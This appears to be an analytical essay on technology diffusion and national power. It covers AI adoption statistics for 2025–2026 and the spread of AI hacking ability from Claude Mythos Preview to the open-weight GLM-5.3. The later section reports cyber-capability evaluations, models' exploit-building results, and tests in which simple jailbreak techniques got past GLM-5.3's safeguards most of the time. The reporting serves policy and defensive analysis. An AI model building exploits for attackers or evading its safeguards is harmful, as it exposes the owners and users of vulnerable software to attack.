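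The move out of farming raised American productivity a great deal. In 1849 the average American worker produced about $168 a year in agriculture, $410 in industry and $500 in services, and 60% of workers were in agriculture. By 1909 only 30% were. If output per worker in each sector had stayed at its 1849 level, that shift would have raised the national average by 30%, from $286 to $372. The same calculation gives about 4% for Britain, which had far fewer farm workers left to move. The shift alone would therefore have raised American output per worker by about 25% relative to Britain's. The actual relative gain between 1850 and 1910 was 39%.

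These results are awkward for both theories, because steel, cars, dyes and machine tools all belong to manufacturing. They count more against leading-sector theory, which requires a few new industries to account for most of the growth. Diffusion theory predicts gains across the economy, and the gains in services fit that. Broadberry and Irwin link them to high-volume, low-margin business methods that began on the railways and spread to steamship lines, urban transport, telegraphs and telephones. Machinery also helped American farms produce more per worker. Ding therefore seems right that broad adoption mattered, but his case for giving machine tools so large a role seems weaker.

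The date when the United States overtook Britain is also disputed. Broadberry and Irwin place it in the 1890s for output per worker but about 1910 for income per head, which took longer because a smaller share of Americans had jobs. In *Changing economic leadership*, Frankema, Woltjer and Smits concluded from a new comparison of productivity for about 1910 that the United States took the lead earlier than Angus Maddison's widely used estimates suggest. The earlier this happened, the less a technology still spreading in 1900 can have contributed to it.

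### Britain before 1840 and Japan after 1960

Ding gives a similar account of Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840, when it overtook France and the Netherlands. Ding attributes the later growth in productivity, industrial output and income per head to the spread of machinery and the factory system through many industries, helped by a large class of mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Cotton is the natural choice for leading-sector theory because its production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But according to Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, textiles contributed only a small part of the later growth. That growth also began decades after the inventions.

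Japan, by contrast, never overtook the United States, although leading-sector theory implied that it would. From 1960 to 1990 Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's, and in the 1980s it excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics. But its progress towards American levels of income and productivity stalled in the 1990s. The United States had adopted computers across its economy, including in services, and had a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists.

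Japan is probably Ding's best case, since it led in invention but lagged in adoption. However, its share and property prices also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the banking troubles that followed would have slowed growth no matter how many computers its firms had bought.

### Criticisms and replies

*Asia Policy* published a roundtable on Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, with a reply from Ding (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). One reviewer, David Kang, suggests more simply that Japan failed to match the size of the American economy because it had too few people. He estimates that Japan had about a third of America's population, so it would have needed three times America's income per person. China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's income per person.

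Ding answers that power depends on both the size of an economy and its efficiency, and that Japan was a serious challenger by that measure. He also corrects the population figure to about half. In the early 1990s Japan reached 71% of American gross domestic product (GDP) and about 85% of American GDP per person. Multiplying the two, a common way to combine them, gives Japan 0.71 × 0.85, or about 60% of the American score. China now has about 65% of American GDP but four times the population, so its GDP per person is about 16% of America's and its score is about 11%.

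Ding's reply works if the question is which country is more productive, but Kang's point still stands for total economic size, which can matter more when a country has to pay for a large army or many data centres.

The small number of cases is a more general weakness. Ding studies three industrial revolutions, the United States is one of the rivals in two of them, and the countries differed in many ways besides how they adopted technology. His book adds a statistical comparison of more countries, but that tests whether countries with more software engineering training use computers more, not whether adoption makes a country a great power.

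It is also hard to say which technologies are general-purpose. Some economists would include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Ding's thesis names iron and steam power as candidates for both a leading sector and a general-purpose technology in Britain's industrial revolution, so the same growth in ironmaking could support either theory. If a technology counts as general-purpose only once it has transformed an economy, the claim that general-purpose technologies transform economies is true by definition.

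Daniel Drezner argues in the roundtable that the theory is of little use to governments unless they can recognise such technologies in advance. Ding points to work by Sergio Petralia, who counts how many different classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. A method like this can show early on which technologies interest inventors in many fields, but not whether ordinary firms will go on to use them.

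Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen would like Ding to specify in advance which schools and institutions work, so that he does not infer good institutions from successful adoption. Ding concedes he has not done this. He says the institutions have changed in form, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but still serve to spread engineering knowledge widely. That describes the past reasonably well, but it gives a minister little help in choosing between two training programmes.

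The theory also largely leaves out politics. Drezner observes that adoption creates losers as well as winners, and that few politicians will invest in something whose benefits take decades to appear. Wei and Solingen note that governments sometimes block a technology, as the Trump administration has done with renewable energy. In his reply, Ding suggests that decentralised systems of science and education may respond better to demand for new skills, and cites the training programmes in America's CHIPS and Science Act as an example of long-term investment. He adds that leaders can at least avoid harmful steps such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers.

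### What the theory covers

In a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE, Ding says that his book asks how technology helped Britain lead in productivity and economic efficiency, and that it does not fully explain how Britain became a great power. On that narrower question, the evidence is fairly good. Germany and Japan both show that a country can dominate new industries without becoming the most productive economy, but adoption is only one of several plausible reasons why the United States did better.

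The theory does not cover sudden military advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and the value of that monopoly did not depend on how many American industries used nuclear physics. A frontier AI model that could disable an enemy's air defences would give its owner a similar advantage, even if only for a few months.

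The theory also does not cover catastrophes, because the damage from an engineered disease or from AI that nobody can control does not depend on which economy is more productive.

Even on productivity, AI may not follow the historical pattern. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and drive its own spread. In Ding's cases, adoption was slow largely because people had to learn to use each new technology. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers who adapt new tools to each firm, adoption might take years instead of decades, and the country with the best models could turn its lead into productivity before its rivals caught up.

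## AI use in the United States, China and other countries, 2025–2026

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, but Microsoft estimates that neither country has an especially high share of people who use generative AI. It estimates that 33% of working-age Americans used it in the second quarter of 2026, which ranked the United States 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates, which has no frontier model of its own, reached 73%. In Ding's historical cases, the country that used a technology most widely pulled ahead, so this ranking could matter a great deal if it measures the kind of use that makes an economy more productive.

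### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft uses usage data sent by Windows computers to estimate the share of each country's population aged 15 to 64 that uses AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They multiply the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, by an estimate of how many working-age people have a desktop computer or tablet. They then add people who use AI on phones, assuming that the ratio of mobile to desktop use is the same for AI as for web traffic.

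Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and 60% of working-age people have a computer. Misra and colleagues would then estimate that 24% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If mobile traffic is half as large as desktop traffic, they would estimate that 12% use it on a phone. To avoid counting people who do both twice, they treat the two habits as independent and subtract 24% × 12%, or about 3%, which gives a total of 33%. But people who use AI on a computer are more likely to use it on a phone too. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the total would be 24%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may inflate the result slightly.

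Many Windows users, particularly in Europe, decline to send data. Where the share who agree is below the global average, the method mixes the country's own figure with the worldwide one. For a country with half the average rate of agreement, a raw figure of 40% and a worldwide figure of 16% produce an estimate of 28%. This prevents small samples from producing extreme estimates, but it also pulls the estimates for some countries with heavy AI use towards the worldwide figure. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. In the first quarter of 2026, the United States ranked 21st with 31.3%, followed by Denmark, Germany and Poland, all within 0.3 percentage points of it.

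### The results

The first three columns below come mainly from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last column gives Microsoft's second-quarter results, published in September, as reported in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

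| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
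| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | not in the top 25 | no figure reported |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The share of the world's working-age people using AI rose by about 0.2 percentage points a month in 2025 and about 0.33 points a month in 2026, measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the next. At the 2026 pace, half would be using AI in about eight years. Adoption usually speeds up in the middle of an S-curve, so it could well happen sooner.

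Income explains much of the ranking. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks for AI use and for GDP per person, though the United States used AI less than its income would predict. Internet access matters too. In the 15 countries with the lowest access in their sample, only 9% of working-age people used AI, but 23% of those with a connection did, slightly more than in the other countries. People who are online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those who are not, so people who get a connection later may use AI less.

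Percentages also don't show how many people use AI. The 33% of working-age Americans who use it are roughly 70 million people, while the UAE's 73% is about 7 million. If national power depends on total output as well as efficiency, as David Kang argued against Ding, the UAE's lead matters little.

Microsoft links South Korea's rise in AI use partly to better Korean in OpenAI's models. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, and Korean use climbed as the later models came out. Government programmes also encouraged adoption, and a fashion for turning photographs into cartoons with ChatGPT brought in millions of new users in April 2025, so Microsoft cannot say how much of the rise the better models caused. Its explanation is plausible, though, and if it is correct, progress at the American frontier increased AI use in another country.

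### Two very different counts for China

The latest figure for China in Microsoft's published tables is 16.3%, for the second half of 2025. China is not on Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Use in Russia, the slowest-growing country on that list, grew by 24.6%, so China's share in the first quarter of 2026 should have been no higher than about 19%.

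Chinese officials count far more users than Microsoft, whose 16.3% comes to about 160 million people. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports an estimate by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, that more than 700 million people, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. CNNIC counted 515 million a year earlier.

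The fourfold gap between the two counts is much more likely to come from coverage than from their different age ranges. Microsoft's list of services leaves out Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi, three popular Chinese chatbots. The research firm QuestMobile estimated that Doubao alone had about 170 million monthly users in the autumn of 2025, more than Microsoft's total for the whole country. Misra and colleagues also warn that their data on China are partly limited. The age ranges cannot explain a gap this large. Even if a quarter of CNNIC's users were children or over 64, the rest would make up more than half of China's working-age population.

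Microsoft's estimate also depends on the period chosen. Misra and colleagues put China's share at 20% using a three-month average from after DeepSeek released its popular model in January 2025, and at 15.4% using data going back to late 2024, when the share was around 8%.

CNNIC's figure is probably closer to the number of people who have at least tried AI. CNNIC belongs to a government that wants to show progress, and its figure is an estimate, but Microsoft's figure is too low to account for the users of even one large Chinese app. China may therefore be ahead of the United States in individual use, although the two counts differ too much to be sure.

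### From a visit to a working day

Neither count measures how much people use AI. In *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's figure treats a single visit the same as daily use. Microsoft excludes people with under 90 minutes of activity a month, but that includes all the computer activity it tracks, so someone who works all day in a spreadsheet and asks ChatGPT one question still counts as an AI user.

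Wang's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) reports that the number of times people in China used general AI assistants and AI office tools more than doubled in a year. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions and 38% use it to work on text. Heavier uses, such as agents that work for hours, need far more computing power, and American export rules limit China's supply of chips.

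Surveys of firms are more relevant to Ding's theory. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and about 18% of businesses reported using AI at the end of 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The two surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, so they cannot show whether the United States or Europe is ahead.

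Misra and colleagues cite a much higher figure from the consultancy McKinsey, which found that 78% of organisations use AI in at least one business function. A company with 50,000 staff counts if one team uses a chatbot to write advertisements. Taken alone, the McKinsey figure makes adoption look nearly complete, while the Census figure from August 2025 makes it look barely begun.

Countries also rank differently by firms' use of AI than by individuals' use. In 2024 Denmark had the highest share of firms using AI in the European Union, at about 28%, while France was below the average, at about 10%. In Microsoft's count of individual users for early 2025, France was ahead, at 41% to Denmark's 27%. Some French people must be using AI at home, for their studies, or at work without telling their employers. If Ding is right about what makes countries productive, Denmark's wider use by firms is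 more valuable than France's wider use by individuals.

### Is China bad at putting AI to use?

Ding argued in a 2023 article that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading inventions through its economy than at making them. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries, into those that measure invention and those that measure spread. China's average rank was about 14th for invention and about 47th for spread. Ding thinks foreign observers overrate China because they look at its research output and consumer successes such as mobile payments, and miss how slowly its businesses have adopted cloud computing and industrial software.

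Ding has also compared how many places can train AI engineers. He counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This is a strange measure for his purpose, since his own history of machine tools centres on ordinary engineers, and a college can train plenty of them without publishing conference papers. The ranking exercise is more persuasive, but it relies on his judgement of which indicators belong in which group, and the data are older than ChatGPT.

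The Chinese government seems to share some of his worry. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of users in key fields by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan makes adoption the goal, in line with diffusion theory. But a target is weak evidence of success, and officials who have to meet one may count a hospital as an AI user even if its doctors ignore the chatbot it installed. A month earlier, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had similarly named slow adoption by large, established organisations as the main bottleneck.

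Those who think China is already ahead in spreading AI point to CNNIC's count of 700 million users, to cheap models that anyone can download, and to factories. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But it has many more factory workers than any rich country, so its lead per worker is much smaller. Most industrial robots also run on fixed programs, not the kind of AI that Ding's critics have in mind. Still, the scale of these purchases suggests that China is not bad at adopting technology in general.

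Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in 2025, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people elsewhere. DeepSeek is free, needs no credit card, and works in countries where American companies offer no service. Yicai Global reports that CNNIC found the top six models on one global usage ranking were all Chinese. Such a ranking depends on whose traffic it counts. One based on a marketplace that resells many models, for example, would miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

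The market shares also make use look more widespread than it is. By Microsoft's count, only 8.4% of working-age Belarusians used AI, so if DeepSeek's 56% share refers to users, it reached about 5% of the working-age population. Foreign use does more for China's influence than for its productivity. When a Kenyan company runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, Kenya gets the gain in output, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing.

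Evidence since 2023 has weakened Ding's argument as it applies to consumers. It has done much less to test his main claim, which is about businesses, because no Chinese survey of firms is comparable with the American or European ones. An accurate count of Chinese firms that use AI in their ordinary work would be more informative than further growth in the number of chatbot users.

### Why the economic effects may be slow

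In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades to unfold, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Laboratories can improve a model in months, but a product then has to be reliable enough to sell, and firms have to change how they work to gain from it. The slowest step determines when the gains arrive.

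Safety concerns are one reason AI adoption is slow. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its signals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor usually knew about the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think that mistakes like this justify caution, and that rules and liability will keep adoption slow in medicine, finance and transport.

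The second obstacle is organisational. The argument is that organisations will gain little from AI until they restructure, just as Paul David argued that factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them. The third obstacle is that some knowledge comes only from doing a job under real conditions. A company testing driverless cars has to start with a few cars on a few streets and expand gradually as it learns what goes wrong, because mistakes can kill people. Better simulations help, but they cannot include problems that nobody has met yet.

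Narayanan and Kapoor also look at how much people use AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, so it had hardly started to affect output despite being widely used.

On this view, a country would gain more from improving hospital procurement or training managers than from a few months' lead in AI models.

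### Can agents do the reorganising?

Critics reply that AI can help with its own adoption, a possibility Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised about Ding's theory. An AI agent can read a company's records, write the software that connects them to a model, draft new procedures and answer staff questions about them.

How much time agents save depends on what else has to happen. An insurer might need 12 months to connect its systems, 12 to retrain staff and 12 to satisfy its regulator, one after the other. If agents cut the first job to one month and halve the second, the total falls from 36 months to 19. Even if agents did the first two jobs instantly, the insurer would still need a year to satisfy its regulator, unless the regulator also worked faster. New companies can avoid some of this work because they have no old procedures to replace, but a new bank or hospital still needs a licence and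 customers who trust it.

AI's effect is easiest to see in software development. Microsoft reports that developers accepted 83,000 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) made with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise. Uploads of code to GitHub, the main site where developers share their work, grew by 78% in a year, to 380 million in the first quarter of 2026. Such fast adoption is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to spread.

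Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that software faces few of the obstacles they describe. Programmers can test code easily and undo a bad change, their records are already in a form that a model can read, and no regulator has to approve most of what they write. Twice as much code also doesn't mean twice as much useful software. US employment of software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025, and by March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year before, so companies had not yet used agents to get by with fewer programmers overall. Microsoft suggests that cheaper software is creating more demand for it. That is plausible, but the employment figures would look much the same if the new code were worth little.

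Outside software, the signs are weaker, and many come from companies that sell AI. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reports that the number of daily users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold and that firms were using agents in core operations. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's own survey, 58% of AI users worldwide say they are producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, but only 26% think their leaders clearly agree on an AI strategy. In Singapore, which ranks second in the world for AI use, 24% think so, and workers have taken up AI much faster than their employers have planned for it.

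*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

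That survey came out in February 2026, before most of the year's growth in agents, and executives may miss small gains or credit them to something else. Even so, its results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than their critics' view. Agents had changed programmers' work within a year, while most firms that used AI could not yet see a difference in their results. The critics' case would be much stronger if large, regulated firms with old computer systems began to report gains as quickly as software teams adopted agents.

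## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: how fast hacking ability spread in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic did not make it generally available. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to it on some of the same tasks. Attackers face few of the obstacles that slow firms down, so a lag of a few months matters much more for hacking than for productivity.

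### A jump in April and a restricted release

Claude models were already good at finding *vulnerabilities*, the flaws in software that let attackers in. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 of them in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks early in 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

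Mythos Preview could also write sophisticated *exploits*, programs that use a vulnerability to break in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested in April, brought some of the largest jumps it has seen. On AISI's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on one reverse-engineering task (working out how a program operates without its source code) that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

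Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same hacking ability eventually and wanted defenders to have it first. They say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

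Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes in detail how Mozilla used the model. A few months earlier, its engineers write, AI-generated bug reports were mostly a nuisance because they looked plausible, were often wrong, and took time to check. The engineers then built a system that requires the model to write and run a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which filters out most false alarms. They developed it with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access.

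Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which an attacker might trigger through ordinary browsing. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the flaws its AI system found had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so humans still did a large share of the work.

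The engineers also saw where the models failed. They tried many times to escape Firefox's *sandbox*, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. Mozilla had since closed that whole route with a change of design, and the attempts got nowhere. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the organisation concludes that defenders now have "a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

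### GLM-5.2 and the British and American tests

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at roughly half the running cost. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had used *distillation*, training the model on the outputs of stronger ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer Axios's request for comment. If the researchers were right, selling access to a frontier model helps rivals catch up, which is a reason to limit access even when no customer is a criminal.

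The US government's testers ranked the model lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, and well below Mythos Preview's. One of CAISI's two main tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and counts how many of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to taking control. The other, CTF Archive, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

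| Share achieved in CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF Archive | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so a customer of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would have got less help than these scores suggest. GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

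AISI compared open-weight and closed models in two ways. The first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 need only a technical background, 25 need about one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

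The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, on the narrow tasks. On the network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

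DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance dropped more sharply on longer tasks. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best hacking model even when it was released. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just has trouble staying on track in a long task.

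The open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek network runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if each had some small chance of success, rather than all stalling at the same step.

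In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model known to have finished the whole simulated attack, completing all 32 steps in one of ten runs. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, though, it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

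Succeeding in one run in ten is a large change from never succeeding, because an attacker can keep trying. But the simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no defenders, it was built with a path for the attack, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. During the two weeks, selected security partners could use the model, and maintainers of open-source software could ask for a scan of their code. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, but admitted that it could not control how people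 modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this vetting, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the middle of August, Anthropic had limited Mythos-level ability to selected users for more than four months. Z.ai's delay, by contrast, could help a few partners fix what they found but was far too short for most organisations to act.

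GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, but the security research firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks it was given.

### Which abilities had spread by the autumn

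GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to contradict *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 for the skill that CyberGym measures. Lee and Barry's index combines several hacking tests, so a high score on one cannot make up for lower scores on the rest. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

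Z.ai's own figures show the same pattern. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen compare its results with those of Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that lacks the hacking safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also covers the tests by Anthropic and Irregular.

| Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Tester |
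|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower | Z.ai |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 | Z.ai |
| The same, in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
| Attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | Mythos: 14% | Anthropic |
| Multi-stage simulated attacks completed | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set of tests | Irregular |

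GLM-5.3 trails the leading models of its time by a wider margin the further a task goes beyond finding a flaw. It also gained less from extra time, finishing 25 more tasks in the last four hours of the timed test, while Mythos 5 finished 66 more.

GLM-5.3 compares much better with Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm in April. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, but the difference is small enough to ignore, because two government reports published in the same month differed by about as much on GLM-5.2, scoring it 21% and 24%. Anthropic's comparison of 12% with 14% probably also refers to the April preview, since that is the model Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with.

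Z.ai and Anthropic both have reasons to make GLM-5.3 look strong. Z.ai wants users, and Anthropic sells closed models and argues that models like GLM-5.3 need better safeguards. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer who writes as jyn points out Anthropic's financial motive but still believes its warning. The US government has less at stake in that argument, and it put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Four months before the weights came out, the strongest hacking models were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

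Lee and Barry's longer lag of six to seven months depends partly on the date it is counted from. Counting back from the release of the weights gives February, when Opus 4.6 was new and Mythos Preview was still two months away. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch published the figure, gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos announcement. The four-month and six-to-seven-month estimates may therefore differ by less than they appear to.

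By the autumn, the ability to find flaws had spread fully, and the ability to turn a given flaw into a working attack had spread at about the level seen in April. The ability to carry a long attack through a whole network had spread much less. This limit protects people mainly against attackers with little skill or time, because a skilled hacker can supply the planning that GLM-5.3 lacks.

### The preparation window

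In 2026, defenders had just under five months, from 7 April to the end of August, to prepare before the ability to build exploits became generally available. Anyone who had the model before the announcement had a little longer.

Nobody could have known beforehand how long the lag would be. When AISI published its comparison in July, it warned that a lag of four to seven months did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 repeated much of that jump within weeks.

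In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". The first model with a new ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls fast, so more and more people can do so. Stopping the spread would require controls that cover more people and become more intrusive each year. Toner would instead accept that the ability will spread and use the months before it does to strengthen defences against it.

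Her argument fits hacking well because the ability that lets an attacker find a flaw can also let the owner find it and remove it for good. Its weak point is speed, since five months is enough for a browser maker with a hundred engineers to spare to fix its flaws, but probably not for a hospital.

The window also differs between defenders. Suppose a software company uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in May and publishes a fix in July, and a hospital that updates its systems once a quarter installs the fix in October. The company has used its head start well, but the hospital is exposed from July, when attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. From late August, anyone can also download a model that may be able to build the attack.

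### What defenders fixed and what stayed exposed

Mozilla's 423 fixes in April are the clearest gain from restricted access. The total gain may be much larger, since Glasswing participants found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos, which is consistent with defenders finding many more of them.

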